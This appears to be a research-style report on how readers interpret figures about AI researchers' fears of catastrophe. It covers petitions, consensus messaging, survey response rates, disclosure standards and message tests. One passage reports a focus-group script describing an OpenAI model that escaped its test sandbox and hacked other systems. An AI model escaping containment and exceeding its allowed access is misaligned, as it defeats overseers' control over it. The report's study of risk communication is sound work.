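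- The largest group, 533 people, came from Anthropic. That would be 27% of a company with 2,000 employees and 11% of one with 5,000, so the count means little without Anthropic's actual size.

Even with perfect headcounts, these figures would give the share of employees who signed, which may differ from the share who agreed. Unlike the NLP survey, a petition has no place to record disagreement. Employees who didn't sign may have opposed the statement, agreed with it but disliked petitions, or never heard of it. Nearly a quarter of the signers on 28 July were anonymous, so worry about publicity may have kept others from signing. On the other hand, some Anthropic employees may have signed because their chief executive did.

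At best, then, the count gives a minimum for the share who support the request. Even that is doubtful, because The Decoder noted that the signers don't all agree in their published comments. The count also doesn't measure how many employees fear a catastrophe, since someone could want these tools as a precaution against a danger they consider remote.

Readers may not look for the missing denominator. Jie told people about COVID-19 infections in a foreign country. In one experiment, people who read that "100,000 people" were infected judged the risk to be about the same whether or not the text mentioned that the country had a billion inhabitants. In another, people rated the risk at 49 out of 100 when they read only the number of infections, and at 30 to 32 when they also read the infection rate, 0.0001. Adding "1 in 10,000" instead of the decimal did not lower the rating. If readers treat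 petitions the same way, mentioning the size of OpenAI's workforce may barely change their impression unless the writer also gives the percentage. But a reader who learns what percentage of OpenAI's staff signed could easily conclude that everyone else refused.

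## How does the stated size of an expert group change what readers believe?

A consensus message is a statement of how many experts hold a view. The best-known example is that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate. Campaigners hope that readers of such a message will raise their estimate of how many experts agree, which would make them more likely to believe that climate change is real and to worry about it. The worry would then make them more willing to support action. Psychologists call this the gateway belief model, because the estimate of agreement leads to the other beliefs.

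Most of the evidence comes from research on climate change, where nearly all the experts agree. The reported share of AI researchers who fear catastrophe is usually much smaller, and sometimes a minority.

### How far does the effect carry?

For *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) recruited 10,527 people online. A third of them read the 97% message, and another third read a control message. The table shows the difference between the two groups' answers.

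| What people reported | Effect of the 97% message, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Share of climate scientists who agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a random reader of the message would estimate higher agreement than a random person in the control group about 63% of the time. The reader would report more worry 51% of the time, barely above the 50% expected if the message had no effect.

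The effects shrink from 0.47 to about 0.09 and then to about 0.02, roughly as they would if each step passed on a fifth of the previous effect. But with some 3,500 people in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.02, so the experiment can't show whether the last step is very weak or doesn't happen at all.

Earlier research found similar results. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, and found that reading a consensus message once raised people's estimates of agreement. Većkalov and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which climate consensus messages raised these estimates by 0.56 standard deviations, but belief and worry by only 0.09 to 0.12. One of those meta-analyses found no effect on support for public action.

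Some researchers doubt that the later steps happen. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, which reanalyses an influential 2015 experiment, lists several studies in which consensus messages failed to change beliefs or support for policies, including two in which the message backfired among some groups. Rode and colleagues (2021) call the evidence mixed and note that support for the model comes particularly from studies that question the same people before and after the message. People who answer the same question twice may guess what the experimenter hopes to see.

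If these results carry over to AI, a percentage in a news story will change what readers think researchers believe much more than it changes how worried the readers themselves are.

### Numbers, phrases and pie charts

In *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015) compared five wordings of the consensus that humans are causing climate change. They showed 1,116 American adults a made-up news page with an advertisement from a scientific society. The advertisement attributed that view to "97.5%", "97%", "97 out of 100", "more than 9 out of 10" or "an overwhelming majority" of climate scientists. A control group saw an advertisement for a mobile phone instead. Everyone then estimated the percentage of climate scientists who hold the view, without being able to look back at the page.

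The control group, which had read a phone advertisement, gave an average estimate of 63%. The average was 78% among people who had read "97.5%" and 62% among those who had read "an overwhelming majority", so only the number raised estimates. Certainty followed the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated theirs at 68 after reading the number and 46 after reading the phrase, compared with 49 in the control group.

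Readers' estimates were about 13 points higher across the four numerical wordings than for the phrase without a number. More precise wordings also produced higher estimates, but perhaps only because "more than 9 out of 10" gives a lower number than the others.

In a second experiment, Myers and colleagues asked some people to guess the share before reading the true figure. These people later gave higher estimates than those who had not guessed, perhaps because learning they were wrong made the figure more memorable. A newspaper could likewise ask readers to guess what share of AI researchers find a catastrophe plausible before showing them the 36%.

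*How to communicate the scientific consensus on climate change* compared plain text with a pie chart and with metaphors that likened climate scientists to doctors or engineers. According to Real Good Center's *How to Talk About Climate Change Science* (2016), the more than 1,000 participants thought they were answering an opinion poll. Mother Jones (2014) reports that the plain sentence raised estimates of agreement by 17.9 points and the pie chart by 14.4. The metaphors raised estimates by less. Among Republicans, the pie chart worked best.

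The *New York Times* essay that likened AI researchers to aircraft engineers used a similar metaphor. The climate result suggests readers would learn the size of the share better from a plain sentence. But the metaphor was also meant to show why the share should matter to a passenger, and an experiment that measures only estimates of agreement would not test that.

### When fewer experts agree

Fewer experiments have varied the share itself. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, some people read that agreement among climate scientists was high, and others that it was relatively low. The average estimate of agreement rose from about 79% to 92% in the first group and fell by about as much, from 79% to 67%, in the second.

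*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) found that reports of even modest dissent among scientists reduced support for environmental policy. This is surprising, because the 97% message barely changed support in the 27-country experiment. Perhaps dissent gives people a reason to wait, whereas agreement about a problem doesn't tell them which policy to back.

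In 2018, Sedona Chinn, Daniel Lane and Philip Hart also varied the stated level of agreement among scientists. People who read about a higher level thought the science was more certain. On nonpolitical topics, those who thought so were also more likely to agree with the scientists and support related policies.

A large majority may not be enough to persuade people either. Većkalov and colleagues gave a third group the 97% message plus a sentence saying that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. The extra sentence did not make people more worried or more likely to consider climate change a crisis. This may be because 88% leaves noticeable dissent, or because people learned little from the figure, having already guessed it to within about 4 points on average.

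Johnson (2018), in *“Counting votes” in public responses to scientific disputes*, tested shares below one half as well as above it. He gave each of 2,600 Americans a mock article about two groups of scientists who disagreed on one of eight subjects, such as dietary salt or dark matter. The split between the groups took one of 13 values, from 100–0 through 50–50 to 0–100. It had a small effect on how much agreement readers saw among the scientists, and a smaller one on readers' opinions about the subject or about science.

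Johnson's study had about 200 people for each split but only 25 for each combination of split and subject, so it could easily have missed an effect that occurs with only one subject. If people give a minority's view more weight when it is a warning, an average across subjects such as salt and dark matter might hide this.

Readers are also left unsure what to conclude from a share below one half. Landrum and Slater point out that "97% of scientists agree" implies that readers should believe what the scientists believe. The 36% in the NLP survey has no such implication. A reader who follows the majority would side with the 64% who disagreed and might feel reassured. Another might be alarmed that specialists can't agree on whether a catastrophe is plausible.

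### A split with a quotation from each side

News stories about a split among experts often quote one person from each side. Critics call this false balance when nearly all the experts are on one side. Northwestern University (2022) describes research in which false balance led people to doubt the scientific consensus on climate change. An obvious remedy is to print how many experts hold each view next to the quotations.

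Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this works. He showed 393 Americans how a panel of leading economists had answered one of four questions. On two of them, most of the panel agreed with a statement (93% and 86%) and hardly anyone disagreed. On the other two, the panel was divided:

- 40% agreed and 24% disagreed that automation was a central reason why typical American wages had stagnated.
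- 38% agreed and 36% disagreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs.

The remaining economists were uncertain. Half the participants saw only these percentages, and the others also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

When most of the panel agreed, people who read the comments perceived much less agreement among the economists, even though the exact figures were on the same screen. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. When the panel was divided, the comments made little difference.

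Koehler found a similar pattern with film reviews. People saw how many critics had liked or disliked a film and estimated its overall score out of 100. In one version, adding the most positive and the most negative comment lowered the average estimate for acclaimed films from 89 to 84, but left the estimate for mediocre films at about 54.

The 36% to 64% split is closer to Koehler's divided panels, so a journalist who prints it with comments from one worried and one unworried researcher probably won't make the field seem much more divided than it is. That risk is greater when the result is lopsided. But Koehler mainly measured how much agreement people saw, and a reader can judge that correctly while misjudging the size of each side.

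One of Koehler's explanations for the results is that two opposing comments may lead people to picture two camps and shift their estimates towards an even split. A reader could then remember the share of worried researchers as nearer to half than to 36%. Koehler suggests testing this by showing comments in proportion to the number of experts on each side. For the NLP survey, that would mean about four comments from worried researchers for every seven from those who disagreed. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* discusses the similar idea of inviting more guests from the larger side to public debates.

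The order of the comments affected one result, people's willingness to base policy on the panel's view. They were more willing when the first comment came from an economist who agreed with the statement (3.25 versus 2.87 on a five-point scale).

### What readers guessed beforehand

A reader who supposed that 10% of AI researchers were worried will probably raise that estimate on hearing 36%, while one who supposed 70% will lower it. Let *g* be the reader's guess, *s* the stated share, and *w* the weight that the reader gives to the message, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for accepting it completely. The new estimate is then

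*g* + *w* × (*s* − *g*)

The experiment by Myers and colleagues gives a rough value for *w*. If people who read "97.5%" would otherwise have guessed 63%, as the control group did, then the message moved them 15 of the 34.5 points from 63% to 97.5%, so *w* is about 0.4. With the same weight, reading "36%" would move someone who had guessed 10% up to about 20%, and someone who had guessed 70% down to about 56%.

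If half of an audience guessed 10% and the other half 70%, the message would lead the first half to double its estimate and the second half to cut its estimate by a fifth. The average would fall from 40% to about 38%, so an experimenter who looked only at averages might conclude that the message had almost no effect. The message raises the average estimate only if the average guess was below 36%.

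The climate research supports the idea that readers' initial guesses matter. In the 27-country experiment, the message had a larger effect on people who had underestimated the agreement more. It also had a larger effect on people who trusted climate scientists less, apparently because their initial guesses were lower. This suggests that distrustful readers don't simply ignore such figures. However, Većkalov and colleagues found weak evidence that the message did not increase worry more among low guessers than among others.

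People can also change their opinions about AI in opposite directions after receiving the same information. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, self-described experts were the only group in which everyone who changed their estimate of the risk lowered it, though the group was small. The event presented arguments, not the share of researchers who fear catastrophe, so the cause may have been different.

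To predict whether "36%" would raise or lower concern, we need to know what the public thinks AI researchers believe. No published poll seems to ask people to guess the share of researchers who fear a catastrophe. Polls usually ask people about their own fears. For example, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, September 2026) reported that about two thirds of respondents warned of a moderate risk.

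People often assume that others think as they do, so a worried public might guess that most researchers are worried too and find a figure of 36% reassuring. Headlines could also raise people's guesses. Someone who read Sandle's report that more than half of AI researchers want to slow or stop frontier development might expect at least that many to fear a catastrophe.

But people may also assume that those who build AI like it more than everyone else does, which would make 36% seem high. Academic experts, at least, do view AI more favorably than the public. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public to rate 71 possible developments in AI. On average, the experts rated them less risky (19% against 35% on the study's scale) and more useful.

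### Can a minority be enough?

For a question such as whether humans are changing the climate, the size of the expert majority is evidence about the answer. Some people argue that a warning can deserve attention even when most experts disagree with it. If a third of the engineers who had inspected a bridge thought it might collapse, few drivers would cross it, even though the other two thirds disagreed.

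Closing a bridge is worthwhile if the probability of collapse times the loss from a collapse is greater than the cost of closing it. If closing it costs $1 million and a collapse would cost $1 billion, the bridge should close when the probability of collapse is above 0.1%. If 36 of 100 engineers put the probability at 10% and the rest put it at zero, the average is 3.6%. With only 3 worried engineers, the average is 0.3%, which is still above the threshold. The number of worried engineers matters because each one raises the average, but they don't need to be a majority to justify closing the bridge.

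The usual reply is that averaging assumes all the engineers are equally reliable. The worried engineers' opinion deserves more than equal weight if they have found cracks in the bridge, and much less if they have only seen a photograph of it. In the second case, the average could fall below the limit. A driver who doesn't know their reasons can't tell how seriously to take them.

The same applies to AI researchers, and it is hard to say which side knows more. The least concerned experts in Field's survey knew the least about safety research, but they may have seen no reason to study a danger they found implausible.

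Expertise in building AI may not help much with predicting its effects either. OODA Loop, a technology news site, quotes Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University, who thinks surveys of AI experts "don't have a good track record" as forecasts. That weakens the worried researchers' case and, equally, the reassurance readers might take from the 64%.

The number of experts can also mislead readers when the experts influence each other. Skeptic's *Who Should You Trust?* gives the example of the claim that four out of five dentists recommend sugarless gum. The dentists attended the same lectures, so their judgements are less independent than the claim suggests. If the errors of *n* experts have a pairwise correlation of *r*, their average judgement is only as informative as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts.

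If opinions within each camp had a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure), the 118 researchers who agreed in the NLP survey would count as 4.8 independent experts, and the 209 who disagreed would count as 4.9. The larger camp would have almost no advantage. Correlation from shared training and reading could therefore matter more than the difference between 36% and 64%.

The bridge calculation also needs a probability, which the 36% doesn't provide. One source is AI Impacts' 2023 survey, where the mean answer to the plain extinction question was 16.2%. A reader who gives the survey a tenth of the weight and otherwise expects no such catastrophe still gets a probability of 1.6%.

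Whether 1.6% justifies an action depends on the action's downsides. It could easily justify more safety testing, but a ban on advanced AI would also give up medical and economic benefits that may be very large, whereas a driver who avoids one bridge can usually take another. The argument from high stakes also needs some limit, because a few qualified people will warn against almost any technology, including vaccines. If every such warning were enough to stop a technology, society would have stopped many that turned out to be safe.

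A share of 36% is harder to dismiss than a handful of dissenters, but it doesn't settle the matter. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* observes that a minority opinion held by a significant proportion of experts causes difficulties for scientists, students and the public, and that it isn't obvious how best to deal with it.

Readers may not reason about risk as the bridge argument recommends. Koehler's participants were less willing to let expert opinion guide policy when they saw less agreement among the experts, and Aklin and Urpelainen found that dissent reduced support for environmental rules. Some readers who hear "36% of researchers find a catastrophe plausible" could similarly conclude that governments should do nothing until the researchers agree.

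## What happens when readers are told about response rates and sampling?

A newspaper that reports the share of AI researchers who are worried can also report how the survey team found the researchers and how many replied. Professional associations want survey teams to publish most of this information. In experiments, however, readers mainly trust surveys that are large or whose results match their own views, and the response rate matters mostly to educated readers who are interested in the topic.

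### What the standards require

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) runs a Transparency Initiative for organisations that promise to disclose their methods. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) lists twelve items that must accompany a result, including who paid for the survey, the exact questions, how the team recruited people, and how many answered. The response rate isn't on the list, but AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires researchers to supply the figures needed to calculate it within 30 days of a request. AAPOR's members amended the code in June 2026. According to the association's summary of the changes (AAPOR, 2026), researchers must now make the required information easy to find and acknowledge the limitations of their design.

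ESOMAR and WAPOR, two international associations for opinion research, have similar rules. Their *Guideline on Opinion Polls and Published Surveys* (2014) requires researchers to publish the sponsor, the wording and the sample size, but they need to give the response rate and any known nonresponse bias only on request. Researchers must also publish the percentage of "don't know" answers if it could change how people interpret the result. By that rule, a report of the 36% in the NLP survey should include how many people didn't take a side.

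The European Survey Research Association gives stricter advice in *Reporting on Opinion Polls in the Mass Media* (2026). It advises journalists to find out who could have been in the sample, how the polling organisation selected people, how many it invited and how many answered. The last two numbers give the response rate. If the organisation won't provide these details, the association advises journalists not to report the result.

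ESRA also considers response rates irrelevant to the quality of non-probability samples, such as groups of volunteers. It isn't obvious whether the University College London (UCL) survey used a non-probability sample. O'Donovan and colleagues call their approach convenience sampling, but they randomly selected the authors they wrote to from a larger list. That seems to fit AAPOR's definition of a probability sample, which requires researchers to select people from a known list, with a known chance of selection. The NLP survey doesn't fit that definition because it relied largely on people following a public link. Under AAPOR's rules, its team shouldn't publish a margin of error without explaining the statistical model behind it.

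The Associated Press (AP) tells its journalists to use polls that disclose their questions and methods and come from a source with no stake in the outcome, according to the American Press Institute's *How to report on polls and surveys*. The AP also expects pollsters to correct for some types of people responding more than others, but it doesn't ask for a response rate. HuffPost's *5 Tips For Reading The Polls Like A Pro* adds that the AP won't report results for subgroups of fewer than 100 people. That minimum would exclude Field's average for AI safety researchers, which comes from about ten people.

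Langer (2025) explains in *ABC News' polling methodology and standards* that ABC News rejects convenience samples. Response rates are also hard to compare, as one of Langer's examples shows. In April 2025, 69% of the people invited to an ABC News poll completed it (2,529 of 3,654), but they belonged to a panel and had already agreed to take surveys. If only one in ten of the people originally approached had joined the panel (an invented figure), about 7% of those approached would have completed the poll, close to the UCL survey's 7.6%.

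### How do reports on AI surveys compare?

Scientific American's article on the 2023 AI Impacts survey meets most of these standards. It names some of the funders, says where the researchers had published, and mentions 2,778 respondents and about 20,000 invitations. A reader could work out a response rate of about 14%, though the two numbers are several paragraphs apart. The article doesn't say when the researchers answered or how many of them saw the question about extinction.

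Two campaigning pieces do worse. The web page supporting *If Anyone Builds It* gave the wrong number of respondents. The 2023 New York Times essay that compared AI researchers to aircraft engineers left out part of the survey question, which probably did more harm than leaving out the response rate would have.

### Do readers use the response rate?

Stadtmüller, Silber and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Heuristics in processing Survey Results*, asked 2,427 people in Germany to each rate how much they trusted four invented surveys on European integration. The descriptions varied the response rate, the number of people surveyed, the result, and whether the survey was called representative. The team also gave each person a "sophistication" score from 0 to 1, based on their education and interest in the topic.

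Compared with the baseline description, a response rate of 50% raised trust by 0.83 points among people with the highest score and by 0.15 points among those with the lowest, though the smaller effect could be due to chance. A rate of 30% raised trust by 0.41 and 0.14 points, respectively. So some readers take the response rate into account, but those who know and care least about a topic hardly do.

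These results may not apply to surveys of AI researchers, which have response rates between about 4% and 15%. Readers may dismiss both 5% and 15% as far too low, though someone who knows that such rates are common might see 15% as a good result.

Most other experiments on trust in surveys leave out the response rate. Stadtmüller, Silber and Beuthner (2022), in *What Influences Trust in Survey Results?*, showed 3,313 people descriptions of a survey on tax allowances for commuters. Information about the survey's quality had only a minor effect on their trust compared with their own characteristics. Stefkovics and Kmetty (2025), in *Trust in Survey Results*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Hungary and added a survey about immigration. The table shows how much each detail changed trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

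| Change in the description | US, commuting | US, immigration | Hungary, commuting | Hungary, immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people surveyed instead of 100 | +0.69 | +0.55 | +0.24 | +0.29 |
| 10,000 people surveyed instead of 100 | +1.17 | +0.97 | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| The word "representative" added | +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Random selection mentioned | +0.15 | +0.11 | −0.05 | +0.14 |

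Sample size had the largest effect in every column, but a large sample doesn't remove nonresponse bias. People who judge by size would trust the UCL survey (4,260 responses) more than the AI Impacts survey (2,778), even though a much smaller share of the people UCL invited answered.

The commuting survey was also shown with one of two results, either 36% or 72% in favour of higher tax allowances. In both countries, this made no clear difference to trust, so people don't seem to find a result less credible just because it describes a minority.

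### Trusting the results we like

People's trust in a survey often depends more on whether they agree with the result than on how the survey was done. In the American immigration experiment, people whose own view matched the result trusted the survey about 1.4 points more, a larger effect than that of raising the sample from 100 to 10,000. Stadtmüller and colleagues found a similar pattern in Germany. When a survey's result was 59% rather than the baseline figure, the strongest supporters of European integration trusted it about 0.5 points more and the strongest opponents about 0.6 points less.

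Two earlier American studies reached the same conclusion. In 2017, Ozan Kuru, Josh Pasek and Michael Traugott showed people polls on gun control and abortion with either no information about the methods or a lot of it. People's existing opinions most strongly influenced how credible they found a poll, while the methods had mixed effects. In 2020, Gabriel Madson and Sunshine Hillygus found that people rated polls as more credible when most respondents shared their opinion.

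Agreeing with a poll's result doesn't always have a large effect on how people judge the poll. Holbrook, Lavrakas and colleagues (2025), in *Using Experimental Vignettes in Telephone Surveys*, analysed three experiments from 1997 to 2000, in which interviewers described invented polls to about 2,100 people in Ohio. The polls' stated response rates varied from 20% to 80%. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who agreed with a result rated the poll's accuracy only 0.04 higher. Agreement had a clearer effect on whether people thought politicians should consider the poll, raising the odds by about half.

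Holbrook and colleagues combined the participation rate with four other features, such as the sample size and the sponsor, into one index of quality. On average, the index had no detectable effect on perceived accuracy. The other features could have hidden an effect of the participation rate, so this result doesn't show that people ignored it. The team also found that people responded to quality when they had both the education to understand the details and a reason to examine them, such as a result they disliked.

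If this applies to AI surveys, educated readers will examine the response rate most closely when a result contradicts their opinion. Someone who thinks fears of AI are exaggerated may dismiss the AI Impacts survey for its 15% response rate but not notice that the UCL survey had a lower one.

Giving more details can also lower trust. Holbrook and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Timothy Johnson and others in which American adults trusted a survey less after reading several facts about its methods. Johnson's team suggested that the details may have made people think of the survey's limitations. Trust should fall if it was too high to begin with.

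### Is "7.6% responded" a range or a warning?

Research on other kinds of uncertainty suggests that the form of a disclosure affects how much readers trust what they read. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published experiments, including one on the BBC News website, in which people read figures with or without a statement of uncertainty. Adding a numerical range made people see the figure as less certain but reduced trust only slightly. Saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more.

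In a 2021 study, Claudia Schneider and colleagues showed people information about whether eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. Those who were also told that the quality of the evidence was low trusted the information less than those who were told nothing about its quality.

Although "7.6% responded" contains a number, it is more like Schneider's warning than a range. A range such as "between 31% and 41%" shows roughly how far a share might be from the truth, but with a response rate, readers have to decide for themselves whether 7.6% is bad and how it affects the result. Many will probably ignore it, as the least sophisticated Germans largely did, while others will take it to mean that the survey is worthless. Response rates also make a poor warning because they are a weak guide to bias.

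Readers could also misuse the response rate by multiplying a survey result by it. In the AI Impacts survey, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and the response rate was 15%. Multiplying the two gives about 6%, which a sceptic could present as the share of researchers who are concerned, although it is only the lowest possible share.

### Three disclosures for the same result

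A journalist reporting the 38% could disclose the response rate in at least three ways:

1. "The response rate was 15%."
2. "The response rate was 15%. If concerned researchers were one and a half times as likely to answer as others, the true share would be about 29%. If they were less likely to answer by the same factor, it would be about 48%."
3. "The response rate was 15%. Highly cited researchers were less likely to answer, but those who did were about as concerned as other respondents. The organisers could not check whether worried researchers were more likely to answer."

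The first is short and accurate, but readers can't tell from it whether the true share is likely to be close to 38%. It will also affect some readers more than others, because those who know something about surveys or dislike the result are more likely to use it.

The second gives a range, so van der Bles's results suggest it should reduce readers' trust only slightly. Its weakness is the factor of one and a half, which is a guess. A writer who chose three instead could make the survey look far less reliable, so the sentence has to state the assumption.

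The third version gives readers the available evidence about bias, but the organisers chose which checks to run and publish. Its last sentence is essential, because a journalist who included only the reassuring check would be passing on the survey team's defence of its own work. This version also can't be written for every survey. O'Donovan and colleagues, for example, don't report a comparison of respondents with nonrespondents.

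The second version seems best when there is room for it, because it is the only one that connects the response rate to the share. No published experiment seems to have compared the three on a survey of experts. Researchers could test them by giving each version to a separate group and only the 38% to a fourth group. With about 400 people in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups.

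If the experiment measured only trust, the most reassuring disclosure would look best even if the survey was poor. The experiment should therefore also include a survey with a serious known bias. A good disclosure would lower trust in that survey more than in a sound one. Researchers could also ask people to estimate the share among all AI researchers, which would show how many had multiplied 38% by 15%.

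### Caveats for only one survey

A writer can mislead readers with accurate caveats by attaching them only to the survey with the unwelcome result. Someone who wants to stress the danger of AI could write:

"In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In another survey, to which only 4% responded, 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry."

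Someone who wants to play it down could write:

"In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. A group with funding from effective altruists reported much more concern, but only 15% of researchers answered its survey."

Every statement in both versions is true, but the first leaves out that most researchers didn't respond to the AI Impacts survey either, and the second leaves out that the UCL survey had an even lower response rate.

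The survey teams choose comparisons that favour them. O'Donovan and colleagues note that their 7.6% response rate is in line with the 8% that Bao and colleagues got in a similar survey of AI scientists. AI Impacts compares its 15% response rate with the roughly 10% typical for a survey of its size. Both comparisons are reasonable, but a journalist who repeated only one would make that survey look normal and the other look weak.

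Caveats about sponsors can work in the same way. In the American immigration experiment, people on the left rated their trust in a Fox News survey at less than 2 out of 7, while people on the right rated it at nearly 3.5. Averaged over all participants, the sponsor made little difference. Mentioning AI Impacts' funders may therefore mostly affect readers who already distrust effective altruism. The name for the people who run a survey can also matter. *Public perceptions of pollsters in the United States* (Johnson, Silber and Darling, 2024) found that Americans viewed "pollsters" more negatively than "survey researchers".

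Two surveys can be treated fairly and still need different caveats. AI Impacts' funding is relevant because the AP and ESRA both ask journalists to consider who might benefit from a result. The UCL team isn't neutral about its result either, since it presents the 3% as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term risks. Writers can check for bias by asking whether they would have included the same caveat if the two surveys' results had been swapped.

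ESRA also recommends comparing a surprising result with other studies and examining any discrepancy. For these two surveys, a writer could use the same definition of the response rate and give the same details for both:

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors from leading AI venues in 2023, and 13% completed its survey. Of those who answered a question about the probability of an extremely bad outcome, 38% said at least 10%. UCL wrote to about 100,000 authors of AI preprints in 2024, and 5% completed its survey. Of those who answered a question about their one greatest worry, 3% named existential risk. In both surveys, worried researchers may have been more or less likely to respond than others.

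## What have tests of AI risk messages shown?

No published experiment seems to have compared how people react to different wordings of the same share of worried AI researchers. Most tests of messages about AI compare one danger with another, such as extinction with lost jobs. A few mention experts, but always together with other material, so they can't isolate the effect of mentioning experts.

### "More than 1,000 technology leaders"

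The nearest test varied a count, not a share. In early 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems. That April, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American adults about the idea and randomly gave each person one of three questions:

- The short question asked only whether people would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development".
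- The second question began "More than 1,000 technology leaders recently signed an open letter" and mentioned their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity".
- The third question also gave the critics' reply, that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits".

Support was 57% for the short question, 61% for the one about the letter and 60% for the one that included the critics. YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. But if each question went to about 333 people, the margin of error for the difference between two of them is about 7.5 percentage points, so the letter's effect could have been anywhere from a 3-point drop in support to an 11-point rise.

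Even a clear difference would not have shown the effect of the number, because the second question also added the letter, the type of people who signed it and their fears. To isolate the number, a pollster would have to compare "technology leaders recently signed" with "more than 1,000 technology leaders recently signed".

Ten days later, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans a similar question. It told them that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed. Support was 51%, which Rethink Priorities thinks may be due to its more neutral wording.

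The 10-point gap between the two organisations' polls is weak evidence that "some" persuades fewer people than "more than 1,000", because the same wording can produce results 8 points apart. YouGov had already used its question about the letter in a larger poll earlier in April, and 69% supported a pause then, compared with 61% in the second poll.

### Texts about worried experts

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson compared four short texts about AI risk. The one about experts mentioned the pause letter and described a survey of 2,700 AI researchers in which "the majority of respondents estimated at least a 5% chance of human extinction" or another catastrophe. Of the other three, one explained why AI systems might take their goals too literally, one compared humanity to a child who has to hire an adult to run a company, and one told a story in which people gradually lose control of AI.

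Each of the 100 participants read one text and rated how it changed their level of concern, from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned). They rated their support for regulation the same way.

| Text | Average change in concern | Average change in support for regulation | Average time spent (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried experts | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1:37 |
| Goals taken too literally | 1.24 | 1.60 | 3:05 |
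| Child hiring an adult | 1.36 | 1.60 | 3:11 |
| Gradual loss of control | 1.88 | 2.04 | 4:11 |

The differences between the texts were small enough to be due to chance. With 25 people per text, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is far larger than most effects in research on wording.

Although 80% of readers said the text about experts had made them more concerned, this is also weak evidence that it worked. They could choose between three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less concerned", and they had just read a text plainly meant to worry them. Wilson had no control group that answered the same questions without reading a text.

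The text about experts combined a share, a count of signatories, several famous names and one researcher's ranking of the threats to humanity. It also described catastrophe as the most pressing issue for "many experts", although only 3% of respondents to the University College London survey named existential risk as their greatest worry. If a reader became more concerned, any of these could have been the reason.

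Citing well-known people may not persuade everyone. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026 in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they listened. In the first round, the message was that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

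For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", a closed test environment, and hacked others. The new script was much more persuasive. But it also openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it called AI dehumanizing instead of claiming that it makes people dumber. The incident may well have made the script more persuasive, but the focus groups can't prove it because Engagious made the other changes at the same time.

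Conservatives might react differently to a message about the share of researchers who fear catastrophe than to one citing three executives. A survey of thousands of people is harder to dismiss as one company's publicity, but it doesn't feature anyone the audience recognizes. Nobody seems to have compared the two messages in a test.

In an experiment, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found that the effects of messages about scientific consensus on AI depended on whether people thought scientists work together effectively. Among people who doubted this, the messages worked more through their beliefs, and among those who didn't, more through hope. The experiment measured support for beneficial AI, so it provides little evidence about how people would react to a warning from a minority.

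### Extinction compared with other dangers

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would do most to get them involved, for example by signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

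Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. According to the results section, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups and came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract overstates this by saying that existential risk came last in every group.

The method measures only how messages rank against each other, so a message can come last and still make people more concerned than they would have been without it. Each theme's score also depends on only three messages. The average for mental health was pulled down by one unpopular message, about an AI therapist that left a user unsure what was real.

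For jobs and children, messages that appealed to consensus did less well than messages that stressed a risk. Trippenbach and colleagues did not compare a large share of experts with a small one, or a percentage with a word such as "many", so this result does not show that campaigners should avoid mentioning experts. They also asked what would make people act, whereas journalists who report a survey mainly want readers to understand the result.

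A British trial had a similar result. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the randomised trial from March 2026, in which 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about extinction made people least willing to act, with a score of 14 out of 100. People may be unwilling to act on a danger because they think it unlikely or because they can't see what they could do about it.

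### Does reading about extinction make people more worried?

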